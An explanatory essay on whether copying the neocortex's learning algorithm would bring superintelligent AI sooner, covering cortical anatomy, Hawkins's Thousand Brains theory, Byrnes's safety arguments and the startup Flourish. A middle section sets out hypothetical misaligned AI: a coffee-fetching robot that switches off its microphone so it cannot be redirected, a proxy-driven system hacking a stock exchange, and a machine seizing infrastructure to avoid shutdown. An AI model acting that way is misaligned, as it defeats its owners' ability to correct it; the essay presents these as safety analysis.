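# Brain-inspired artificial general intelligence: would copying the neocortex bring dangerous AI sooner?

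## The neocortex and the ways of copying a brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Brain-like AGI is a proposed kind that would learn and think on the same main principles as the human brain. Nobody has built it, but some neuroscientists and engineers are trying. They focus mostly on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which is involved in perception, language, planning and reasoning. If people find out how the neocortex learns, will dangerous AI arrive sooner? If so, should that change what researchers study, or the order in which they study it? The danger is mainly that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would have aims that its makers did not intend.

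### The sheet and its neighbours

Spread flat, a human neocortex ("cortex" for short) would cover 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres, roughly a square 40 to 45 centimetres on a side. Its grey matter averages 2.6 millimetres thick, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, a paper on how the neocortex develops. According to Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it makes up 75 to 84% of the brain, depending on the study, but contains only 12 to 16 billion neurons. The whole brain has about 86 billion, by the count in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and most of those outside the neocortex are tiny cells packed into the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

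Anatomists divide the sheet into six layers by the size, shape and density of the neurons in each. Signals take a fairly regular route through these layers, which Mahon describes mainly from work on rodents and cats. Sensory input comes from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and lands mostly in layer 4. Neurons there pass it up to layers 2 and 3, which exchange signals with other parts of the cortex and also drive layer 5. Layer 5 sends output down to other brain structures and the spinal cord, and layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus. Little of the traffic comes from outside the cortex. Even in layer 4 of the cat's primary visual cortex, connections from the thalamus make up only about 6% of the contacts.

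The human cortex may have close to 200 areas with different specialities. Many neuroscientists also recognise a smaller unit, the cortical column, a patch about half a millimetre wide that runs through all the layers. Vernon Mountcastle introduced the idea in the 1950s after lowering electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. The neurons along one vertical track all responded to the same kind of stimulation, either of the skin's surface or of deeper tissue, and that kind changed abruptly from one patch to the next. *Columnar connectome* describes a column as containing tens of thousands of neurons.

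It is doubtful that columns are the building blocks of the cortex. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, list three problems that remain after seventy years of improving methods. Stained slices of cortex show no edges between one column and the next. Some areas, including the primary auditory cortex, do not respond in columns. Columns also vary between species and between individuals. In one species, the squirrel monkey, 30% of the animals researchers examined lacked the columns that sort visual input by eye in other monkeys. Haueis and Margulies conclude that "cortical column" has failed as a name for a universal module. They treat the "canonical microcircuit", a repeating pattern of connections without sharp borders, as the leading replacement, though nobody yet knows whether all mammals share it. For copying the cortex, the edges matter less than whether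 all its parts learn in much the same way, which is a separate dispute.

The cortex works with other parts of the brain. Nearly all of it sends signals to the striatum, the main entry point of a group of deep structures called the basal ganglia, and pathways lead from there back to the cortex through the thalamus. *Refocusing neuroscience* describes these loops as helping an animal learn and select its actions. The hippocampus, which stores and recalls memories, is an older and simpler relative of the neocortex, with fewer layers. The hypothalamus lies below all of these structures and regulates hormones and bodily needs such as hunger. The brainstem, also below them, connects the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing and heartbeat.

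Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, sorts all these parts into two groups in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), part of his series on the safety of brain-like AGI. The first group makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. He says it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are random and useless at first and become useful only through learning. The second group, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. He calls it the steering subsystem because it supplies the drives and rewards that direct the learning. The next post, *Two subsystems*, gives a deliberately crude illustration in which a human brainstem might reward gaining social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so that two similar cortices learn very different behavior.

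The steering subsystem can also act without the cortex. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker dispute the division between the two, holding that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex itself. Byrnes says he finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists would agree with his own view.

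### Four different projects

Talk of copying the brain often runs together projects that have little in common.

Some AI is designed without reference to the brain. Its engineers choose whatever performs best, whether or not neurons do anything similar. The most important example is large language models (LLMs), the networks behind today's leading AI systems. LLMs descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which described brain cells as logic devices that are either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how this model laid the foundation for artificial neural networks. But little of the later engineering came from biology.

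Brain-like AGI would borrow the brain's main principles of learning and thinking without copying any individual brain. It would start out ignorant and acquire its own knowledge. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, is trying to build the cortical part of such a system. Its programmers build software from modules patterned on cortical columns. Each module learns to recognise objects by moving a sensor over them.

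Older texts use the term "neuromorphic AI" for brain-like AGI. This is easily confused with neuromorphic hardware, which consists of chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, the junctions between neurons. In Intel's neuromorphic research chip Loihi 2, for example, artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as living ones do. Such a chip can run programs that are not modeled on the cortex, and a brain-like AGI might run well on ordinary processors.

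Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular scanned brain on a computer. A faithful emulation of a person would include what that person had learned and remembered. Emulation requires a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections, and a good account of how each kind of cell behaves, but in principle it does not require a theory of why the arrangement produces thought. In 2024, researchers produced an early and much simplified example by simulating an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, from a map of one fly's wiring.

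### How an artificial network learns

Each unit in an artificial neural network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the answer on. The weights start out random, so the outputs are meaningless at first. Training adjusts the weights, and the hard part is working out how much each of several billion weights contributed to a given mistake. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating these contributions.

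A chain of just two weights is enough to show it. Let the input be 1, the first weight 2 and the second weight 3, and leave out the extra rule, so that the output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose the right answer was 5, and score the error as the square of the gap, which is 1. Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the input:

- At an output of 6, the error grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of increase in the output (the slope of the square at that point).
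- The second weight multiplies a signal of 2, so the error changes with that weight at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4.
- To reach the first weight, the error signal travels back through the second, which multiplies it by 3 and makes it 6. The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its rate is 6.

Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If each step is one hundredth of the corresponding rate, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, the output falls to about 5.74, and the error drops from 1 to about 0.55. Training repeats this process, which engineers call gradient descent.

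The backward step through the second weight is a problem for the idea that the brain works this way. The error signal had to be multiplied by the exact strength of that connection, but a synapse carries signals forward, and a separate return path would somehow need to match its strength. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Byrnes reports wide agreement that living neurons cannot carry out backpropagation itself, though researchers have devised many substitutes that they consider biologically plausible.

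LLMs are trained by the same procedure on an enormous scale. Developers gather trillions of words of text and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is large if it gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. Backpropagation adjusts the weights, and the process repeats through the rest of the text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and the model can use new information only while it remains in the input. A brain-like AGI, as Byrnes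 imagines it, would keep learning for as long as it ran.

### The learning algorithm and the trained model

A learning algorithm is the rule by which a system changes with experience. For an artificial network, the rule fits on a page. The network runs the input forward, compares the output with the target, sends the error back and adjusts its weights. A trained model is what the rule produces after much experience, and it may consist of hundreds of billions of numbers that no person chose. Byrnes points to the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual units in trained vision networks respond to. The units respond to a bewildering variety of patterns, and no one had to design them.

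Brains allow the same separation. On the usual view, what an adult has learned is stored in the strengths of synapses. Mahon cites about 4,850 synapses per neuron in one region of the human temporal cortex. If that figure held throughout, the human cortex would have some 60 to 80 trillion synapses. To understand a whole adult brain, a scientist would have to make sense of all of them. Someone building brain-like AGI would need only the learning rule and a workable starting layout, because the machine could learn the content itself.

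The rule is probably far smaller than its product, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte (fewer than 8 billion bits) and has to provide for the entire body. That is less than one bit for each neuron of the cortex. Byrnes makes this argument about the 50 billion small "granule cells" of the cerebellum, whose exact connections he thinks the genome could not list, and the same reasoning applies to the cortex. Most of the fine wiring has to come from general rules of growth, from chance or from learning. But the argument limits only the length of the innate recipe. Several hundred megabytes is not obviously short, and even a short recipe can be very hard to discover.

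Byrnes says the innate part includes the rules for learning, the rules for producing outputs from what the cortex has already learned, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as learning rates that differ by region and change with age. He expects the wiring plan to be fairly complicated, but thinks engineers could take much of it from published neuroscience and leave some of it out, since people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum. They would still have to build a working substitute for the steering subsystem, then make the code fast and train it. He doesn't rule out that scientists could understand the learning parts well enough in five years, or that it could take a hundred.

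### Timelines, takeoff and training compute

Timelines are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take more or less time. People who agree on the probabilities can still seem to disagree. *Two subsystems* gives the example of two people who both put the chance of AGI by 2042 at one in four. One stresses that it probably won't arrive by then, and the other stresses that the chance is high.

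Takeoff is the transition from modestly useful AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff might last many years, giving governments and companies time to react, while a fast one might take months or weeks. Even if brain-like AGI is decades away, takeoff could be fast once somebody has the algorithm.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it for LLMs as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens, because each token takes roughly two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Faster chips shorten the training time but don't change this total. If a copied cortical algorithm could reach the same ability with a small fraction of the compute, many more groups could afford to train such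 a model.

### Four positions

Some researchers want to find the learning algorithm of the neocortex and run it on computers. Others fear that success would bring very capable AI suddenly and cheaply, and want scientists to hold this research back or do it in a different order. A third group thinks neuroscience now has little effect on the pace of AI. A fourth thinks studying the brain can make AI safer, a view argued in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*.

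These positions overlap. Byrnes studies the steering subsystem for the sake of safety, and in the same series he says he wishes everyone would stop working out the details of how the cortex learns, at least until safety research is much further along. Hawkins has a similar two-part picture of the brain but does not believe machines built on it would put humanity at risk.

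## The case for building AGI by copying the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins has made the best-known case that engineers could copy the cortex within a few decades. He invented the Palm Pilot, an early handheld organiser, then turned to neuroscience and published *On Intelligence* in 2004 and *A Thousand Brains* in 2021. He thinks the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, so anyone who found it could build a machine that learns vision, speech and engineering for itself.

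The idea influenced people who went on to build different kinds of systems. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher in artificial neural networks, has said that when he was a young professor, Hawkins helped convince him that scaling up a simple learning algorithm could lead to AGI. Hawkins agrees about the scaling but thinks Ng's networks use the wrong algorithm.

### One circuit, 150,000 copies

Many neuroscientists expect that people won't be able to copy the brain this way for centuries, because it has so many intricate parts. One of Hawkins's two answers is that much of the intricacy lies outside the cortex, in what he calls the "old brain", which builders of AGI can ignore. He points out that a crocodile can find its way around and care for its young without a proper neocortex, but can't do mathematics.

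His other answer is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere. Some regions have cell types that others lack, but he considers such differences small. He thinks a patch of cortex learns to see because it receives signals from the eyes, and would learn to handle touch if it received signals from the skin instead. Mountcastle proposed this in the 1970s, and neuroscientists still disagree about it. Hawkins divides the cortex into about 150,000 columns, each covering roughly a square millimetre. That number is essentially the cortex's area in square millimetres, so it doesn't depend on sharp borders between columns, which anatomists have failed to find.

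The split between old and new brain is the weaker half of the argument. Birds and reptiles have a pallium, which is closely related to the cortex, and the mammalian cortex works with the thalamus and basal ganglia. Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's framework but instead divides the brain into the parts that learn from scratch and the steering subsystem. Under this division, engineers would need to copy more than the cortex, but still not most of the brainstem and hypothalamus.

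### Neurons that predict

Hawkins thinks a cortical neuron does more than a unit in an artificial network because it has two kinds of synapses. A few hundred are near the cell body, and signals that arrive there can make the neuron fire. The other 95% or so are far out on the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and are too distant to make the neuron fire even if all of them are active at once.

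Hawkins proposes that the distant synapses make predictions:

1. Somewhere between 10 and 40 synapses, close together on one dendrite, receive signals at the same moment and set off a local electrical pulse.
2. The pulse reaches the cell body and raises its voltage a little, which leaves the neuron closer to firing for a short time.
3. If input then arrives at the near synapses, this neuron fires slightly before others that received the same input without the head start.
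4. Its early firing triggers fast inhibition, which silences those neighbours before they can fire.
5. If no input arrives, the voltage sinks back and the neuron stays quiet.

This could let neurons distinguish the same note in different songs. Suppose a group of neurons all respond to the note G, which follows E in one song and C in another. Some of them have distant synapses that respond to E, and others have distant synapses that respond to C. After an E, the first set has a head start, so the G activates only that set. The activity now reflects both the note and the song, and it can prepare the right neurons for the next note. If no neuron in the group has a head start, they all fire, which marks the note as unexpected.

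One neuron can recognise dozens or even hundreds of patterns this way, one for each cluster of synapses. It learns another pattern by growing a new cluster, and the old clusters keep working. With backpropagation, learning something new can disrupt earlier learning because it changes weights that the earlier learning depends on. This difference is much of the reason people hope a cortex-like machine could keep learning for as long as it runs.

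Hawkins believes the brain learns mainly by forming new synapses and hardly at all by adjusting the strength of existing ones. A new synapse takes about an hour to form, which is far too slow to explain how we remember what somebody said a minute ago. To explain faster learning, he conjectures that the brain also keeps "silent" synapses, which release no chemical signal until learning switches them on.

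Hawkins has also said he doubts that anyone can build intelligence without neurons that predict events in time. This looks too strong. For decades, engineers have used networks that keep track of sequences, and LLMs learn mostly by predicting the next token, though their units have nothing resembling a dendrite. Prediction may well be essential to intelligence even if his mechanism is only one way to produce it.

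### Sparse codes

According to Hawkins, a cluster of just 15 or 20 synapses can recognise a pattern, even though the cortex has billions of neurons. Only about 2% of those neurons fire at any moment, he says, and patterns this sparse are very hard to confuse.

If each pattern in a population of 10,000 neurons consists of 200 active ones, there are about 10⁴²⁴ possible patterns. Two patterns picked at random share an average of 4 neurons, because each of the 200 neurons in the first has a 2% chance (200 in 10,000) of belonging to the second.

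A neuron can therefore identify a pattern from a small sample of it. Suppose one of its clusters connects to 15 of the 200 active neurons. The chance that another random pattern includes all 15 is about 2 in 10²⁶. Real synapses often fail to transmit, and Hawkins treats them as little better than on-off switches, so a cluster has to work even when some signals are missing. If any 10 of the 15 are enough to trigger it, there are 3,003 possible sets of 10. Each set has about 8 chances in 10¹⁸ of being active, so the chance of a false alarm is still only about 2 in 10¹⁴.

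By the same arithmetic, a population can hold several possibilities at once. Ten random patterns together use about 1,830 of the 10,000 neurons. The chance that those neurons include all 15 inputs of a cluster tuned to an eleventh pattern is below 1 in 100 billion. A column that has received touch input from only part of an object could therefore keep ten candidates active with little risk of a false match.

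These odds assume the patterns are random. In a working brain, the patterns for a cup and a mug presumably share many more than four neurons, and a designer might want them to, so that what the system learned about one carried over to the other. The calculation shows that sparse codes have ample room for distinct patterns, but not how the cortex would form good ones.

### Location codes

Hawkins also draws on grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, a region outside the neocortex and next to the hippocampus. Each of these neurons fires at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves, and together they help it keep track of where it is. Hawkins thinks every cortical column has something similar, and says there is some experimental evidence for grid cells in the neocortex.

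Three groups, or modules, of grid cells that track an animal's position in a corridor are enough to show the principle. The modules have 9, 10 and 11 cells, numbered from 0, and one cell is active in each. A step to the right moves the activity up by one cell in every module, and a step to the left moves it down by one. After the last cell in a module, the activity returns to cell 0. An animal that starts at (0, 0, 0) reaches (0, 9, 9) after nine steps to the right, (1, 0, 10) after ten and (1, 0, 1) after a hundred.

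No combination repeats until all three modules return to 0 together. Since no two of 9, 10 and 11 share a common factor, that takes 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 cells mark 990 positions. Three modules of 10 cells each would also use 30 cells, but they would always return to 0 together and mark only 10 positions.

When the animal enters a new corridor, its brain picks a random combination as the starting point and stores everything it finds there relative to that point. Two corridors could share some of the same codes. If each is 30 steps long, about 6% of pairs do. Adding a fourth module of 7 cells raises the number of positions to 6,930 and cuts the proportion that overlap to under 1%. Real grid cells cover two dimensions, and their modules differ in scale and orientation, so they have far more codes available.

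Hawkins then extends the scheme from places to things. A coffee cup has its own space of positions, and a fingertip moving over the cup moves through that space. A logo printed on the cup has its own space too. To link the two spaces, he proposes "displacement cells", which represent the difference between two codes. Say the fingertip is at (2, 7, 4) in the cup's space and (7, 1, 10) in the logo's. The difference is (5, 4, 6), wrapping around at the end of each module. If the fingertip moves one step to the right, the codes change to (3, 8, 5) and (8, 2, 0), but the difference is still (5, 4, 6). One displacement is therefore enough to record where the logo is on the cup, however many points the finger touches. A stapler would need a displacement that changes as its two halves open and close. Hawkins says he has not yet worked out how the cells would handle rotation and changes of size.

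Byrnes suspects that all this is an ingenious workaround for the limits of living tissue and that AI has little reason to copy it. A computer can store a position as a pair of numbers and subtract one position from another directly. If he is right, a builder could make something simpler than the original by using Hawkins's idea that objects have their own coordinates without copying the cells.

### Learning by touch, and voting

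In Hawkins's theory, each column uses this machinery to learn complete objects. For example, a column that receives signals from one fingertip might store what the finger feels at the rim of a cup, together with that location on the cup. When the finger moves, the column uses the movement to work out the new location. Once it has learned the cup, it can predict what the finger will feel there before contact. The result strengthens or weakens the guess that the object is a cup.

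One finger may need many touches to tell a cup from a bowl, but four fingers can often do it with one touch. Hawkins explains this by what he calls voting. Suppose one finger's column has narrowed the object down to a cup, a bowl or a tin, and another's to a cup or a jug. Connections between the columns strengthen the candidate they share, so both settle on the cup. Columns for sight can also vote.

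Hawkins thinks that columns at every level of the visual hierarchy recognise whole objects, each from its own part of the view. In the usual account, early areas detect edges, later ones combine the edges into shapes, and only areas near the top recognise whole objects. As evidence for his view, Hawkins cites the many connections in the visual cortex that do not follow the hierarchy. Since each column has its own models, the brain never has to assemble a single picture of the world. The title *A Thousand Brains* refers to these many separate models. The Thousand Brains Project is implementing this scheme in software called Monty.

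The account is less detailed for abstract ideas than for objects that people can see or touch. Hawkins thinks that every idea has a location in some space and that reasoning is movement through that space, so taking a logarithm would be a displacement much like the one from cup to logo. Byrnes found this sketchy in 2019, and still a bit sketchy in the fuller version in *A Thousand Brains*. The gap is serious because science and engineering are the abilities that would make an AGI so useful or so dangerous.

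### The forecast

In a 2019 interview, Hawkins predicted that machines would have human-like intelligence in less than 20 years if AI researchers adopted his account of the brain. He expects such machines to far surpass people eventually, with faster thought, larger memories and a better grasp of physics and mathematics.

Hawkins is confident because he believes the hard part is over. He says he has the right framework, with many details still to fill in, but he does not have an algorithm that a programmer could write down and run. Nobody can tell from the framework how long the missing details will take, and 17 years separated his two books. Byrnes was still impressed, and came to expect brain-like AGI somewhat sooner. He added that too many people claim to know the secrets of the brain for him to put much weight on any one of them. If he could recommend only one author on the details of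 the cortical algorithm, he would choose Dileep George, who co-founded Numenta with Hawkins.

### A map without motives

Hawkins wants superintelligent machines as soon as possible and sees no threat to humanity in them, mainly because of how he thinks the brain works. In his account, the cortex learns a model of the world, which he compares to a map. A map can show the way to a town, but it "has no motivations on its own". Hunger, fear and ambition come from the old brain, so a machine with only a cortex would lack them unless its designers made the effort to add them.

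He also thinks the usual story of a machine running out of control requires two unlikely things. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore every later one, which nobody would design it to do. It would also have to seize enough of the world's communications, production and transport to stop people from switching it off. He concedes that an intelligent machine in charge of nuclear weapons could blackmail its owners, but says a person could too, which is why launching a missile takes several people. He expects designers to build in safeguards, as carmakers do with automatic brakes.

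Byrnes agrees that intelligence and motivation are separate, but objects that people will want machines that do things, and that such machines need goals from somewhere. Hawkins imagines robots building a settlement on Mars and says nobody would want them to lie around in the sun all day. In Hawkins's account of the brain, the cortex might suggest reaching food by crossing a field where tigers live, and the old brain would reject the plan because of the tigers. Byrnes calls the part that approves or rejects plans the "judge" and asks what code the designers would write for the robots' judge.

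If the judge models the world as well as the cortex does, it also needs a source of goals, which is the original problem. If the judge is simple, it has no concept of a Mars settlement, and it can't recognize that finding a lubricant is progress when the lubricant is for a gear in a machine that makes oxygen for the settlers. It would have to learn this by working backwards from the settlement, which is already marked as good. The cortex predicts that an oxygen machine would help to build the settlement, so the judge marks the machine as good too, and so on down to the lubricant. Byrnes thinks that the brain has a mechanism of this sort.

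This design can go wrong in two ways. First, the designers may give the judge a poor proxy for what they want. For example, a company might program the judge to approve whatever raises the share price, and get a machine that hacks the stock exchange. Second, the values the system learns may drift away from the judge's verdicts. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book recommends using the cortex to thwart the old brain.

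Byrnes answers the point about ignored instructions with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its owner is about to ask for tea instead. The robot foresees that the new request would stop it from fetching the coffee. Its judge still scores plans by whether coffee arrives, so a plan to switch off its microphone scores well, even though nobody programmed it to disobey. A broader goal, such as doing what the owner currently wants, would avoid this problem, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to install one precisely. A simple safety device would not be enough either, because a robot far cleverer than the device could look for ways around it.

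Some of Byrnes's readers have questioned whether the choice is so stark. The judge might be a neural network trained to recognise good plans, which could have a sophisticated understanding of them without having wishes of its own. Byrnes accepts that this could work but does not know what examples would teach it to tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. Or designers might leave out the judge and use the artificial cortex only to answer questions. Byrnes once favoured this idea, but became less keen on it as he came to think that solving hard problems requires a mind to choose which thoughts to pursue and which to drop, and that rewards guide this choice.

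Hawkins's argument works for a machine that only models the world, if such a machine can be clever enough to be worth building. It is much less reassuring about robots on Mars. Byrnes says that installing safe goals is an unsolved problem that Hawkins treats as easy, but he does not say that disaster is certain.

### Looking for the algorithm in brain tissue

Hawkins started from a theory, but other groups hope to find the algorithm by mapping the tissue in great detail. In the mid-2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called MICrONS to reverse-engineer cortical circuits and apply their logic to machine learning.

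MIT Technology Review's *Inside the moonshot effort to finally figure out the brain* describes how researchers record the activity of neurons in a piece of cortex and then map the connections in that same piece. They give an animal's neurons fluorescent proteins and shine infrared light into its brain while it looks at something. A protein that absorbs two infrared photons releases their combined energy as one visible photon, so a microscope can record individual neurons, even neighbouring ones. The researchers then kill the animal and infuse its brain with osmium, a heavy metal, so that another team can map the wiring.

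The programme asked whether learning how the brain learns could improve AI. About ten years later, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* described the answer as "closer to 'yes'", which is still some way short of a learning algorithm. The sample was also only a cubic millimetre, while the human cortex has a volume of 400,000 to 500,000 cubic millimetres, estimated from its area and thickness. The sample would reveal a general algorithm only if the rest of the cortex works in much the same way. A wiring map also shows connections at one moment, after the animal has learned, so researchers still have to infer the rule that formed them.

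The Flatiron Institute in New York has a smaller effort of this kind. Dmitri Chklovskii, who leads neuroscience there, argues in the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Brain's Algorithms* (2020) that physical events in neurons, such as the opening of channels in their membranes, carry out mathematical algorithms. He called the question of which algorithm neurons use "a big puzzle".

The largest private investment in solving it is in Flourish, a New York company founded in 2025 by Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams. Reardon led the team behind Microsoft's Internet Explorer and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and Williams was a senior executive at Amazon. In June 2026 *Wired* reported that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth came from Jeff Bezos, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher,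 2026).

George Petrocheilos, an investor at Catalio Capital, says the plan comes directly from MICrONS. His statement appears in a report from the business outlet citybiz, reproduced on Simplify's *Flourish AI* page. Jacob Vogelstein, who conceived and led MICrONS, is now a managing partner at Catalio, which co-founded Flourish. He describes Flourish as "looking for the algorithms underlying intelligence".

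Flourish is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes that resolve much finer structures than light microscopes. Deutscher reports that cortical columns will be one focus. Flourish aims to turn the laboratory's findings into a system called Cortex AI. i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI the 500m bet on brain inspired intelligence* says that the company works on model design and leaves chips to others, and that it had hired around two dozen senior neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March 2026. The company is also developing a memory system inspired by the hippocampus, so that a model can keep learning after its initial training.

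Reardon wants "a synthetic artificial intelligence brain that runs on 50 watts or less". The target is 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop uses, and the human brain uses roughly 20. The company says a single server chip uses some 30 times as much as the brain, or about 600 watts, so even a 50-watt system would use a twelfth of that. But power consumption is a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because a system could meet the target and be good at very little, and an AGI could need a whole data centre.

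Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and Deutscher reports that it is talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run the model. i-SCOOP says a prototype exists, but that Flourish had no product or benchmark result when it raised the money. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) adds that nobody can be sure a single core algorithm exists. According to Citybiz's summary of the *Wired* report, the founders do not really know how to build what they have promised, and are counting on neuroscientists and AI researchers working together to find out.

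The valuation is weak evidence that they will succeed. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), published during the fundraising, reported that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors. Catalio, another investor, had helped to found the company.

The nearest thing to a published result uses the brain of a fruit fly larva rather than a cortex. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial network built from the complete wiring diagram of the larva's brain. The team kept the larva's connections fixed and tested the network on tasks that included sorting small photographs into categories. Enlarging the network along the lines of the original wiring improved its score on the photographs. According to i-SCOOP, the fly network is roughly ten times as efficient as a transformer, the type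 of network behind LLMs. Co-author Joshua Vogelstein is the brother of Jacob Vogelstein, whom Catalio Capital lists as a co-founder of Flourish.

This suggests that evolution can produce wiring worth copying. It provides little evidence about the algorithm Flourish is looking for, because fixed connections cannot show how a brain learns, and a fly larva has no neocortex.

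## The case that a copied cortex would bring superintelligence suddenly and cheaply

Steven Byrnes shares much of Hawkins's picture of the brain but draws a far darker conclusion from it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he expects a small group to work out how the cortex learns, and then to go from its first impressive result to superintelligence within two years, using a handful of chips. "Foom" is slang for a leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, and Byrnes says that most AI safety researchers now consider such a leap extremely unlikely or already disproved.

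His argument comes down to six claims:

1. The cortex is a general-purpose learning algorithm, much the same throughout, and it is the main source of human intelligence.
2. The algorithm is simple enough for the human genome to specify.
3. Nobody has found it yet.
4. LLMs don't have it, and further training won't give it to them.
5. A machine that had it could reach human level with very little computing.
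6. Once such a machine did anything impressive, very little further research would make it superintelligent.

Neuroscientists dispute how uniform the cortex is, and a genome has room for more than a short recipe. Byrnes says the argument also works for the brain as a whole. Little evolution separates chimpanzees from people, yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any further redesign of the brain. There are now eight billion copies of that one design. Someone who wants to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control can try the controls and improve within hours, without a research project or further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to be like this, a single program that can learn any job.

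### A brain with a reward function

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the learning subsystem. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes this subsystem and the steering subsystem as together performing a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In reinforcement learning, a rule called the reward function scores behaviour. A model-based program also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can reject a bad plan without trying it.

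On this account, the cortex learns the predictive model. A second learned component, which engineers call the critic or value function, estimates how much reward a plan will bring. The steering subsystem supplies the actual reward, which is negative for pain and positive for eating when hungry.

The critic can learn by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the one that follows it. Suppose a child opens a cupboard, sees a tin and eats a biscuit from it, for a reward of 1. The estimated values of the cupboard and the tin both start at 0, and each update closes half the gap. After the first biscuit, the tin is worth 0.5 and the cupboard still 0, because the tin was worth nothing when the child opened the door. After the second, the tin is worth 0.75 and the cupboard 0.25. After the third, they are worth 0.875 and 0.5. The child now wants to open the cupboard, although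 the only innate reward was for eating.

Byrnes thinks all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. He cites the discovery of small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. A cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would know how the world is, but he agrees with David Hume that such facts can't establish how the world ought to be. He also points to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would keep making random moves forever and would not start fighting for justice.

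Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will therefore have to write a reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows what code would keep the machine from harming people.

### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that a much better kind of AI would be so profitable that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are huge, but lists exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

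Byrnes also gives the example of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. People were confused about it for decades, until Judea Pearl and others produced a framework that Byrnes calls simple and elegant. He thinks the core of intelligence could be like this, hard to find but easy to understand afterwards. LLMs may help with the search, but he expects them to remain research aids comparable to Google and programming tools.

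Some of Byrnes's readers think engineers have already found most of the algorithm. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader pointed out that several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought that LLMs and the cortex both build a predictive model in roughly the same way, and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. In that case, AGI might be an LLM with some additions. Byrnes thinks the missing ingredient is in the cortex, and that engineers already know most of the useful tricks found elsewhere in the brain.

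### What LLMs are missing

Byrnes believes LLMs will never reach superintelligence, but *Foom & Doom 1* does not argue for this. One example he gives of what they can't do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. In January 2026 he still thought LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of this.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) and the discussion below it come closer to an explanation. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Byrnes imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a simulated world and opening the box after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy. He thinks today's LLMs could not do anything comparable. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound.

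A reader objected that a good enough imitation of people would include their ability to invent things. Byrnes replied that an LLM can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. He doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to learn a subject that was missing from its training data.

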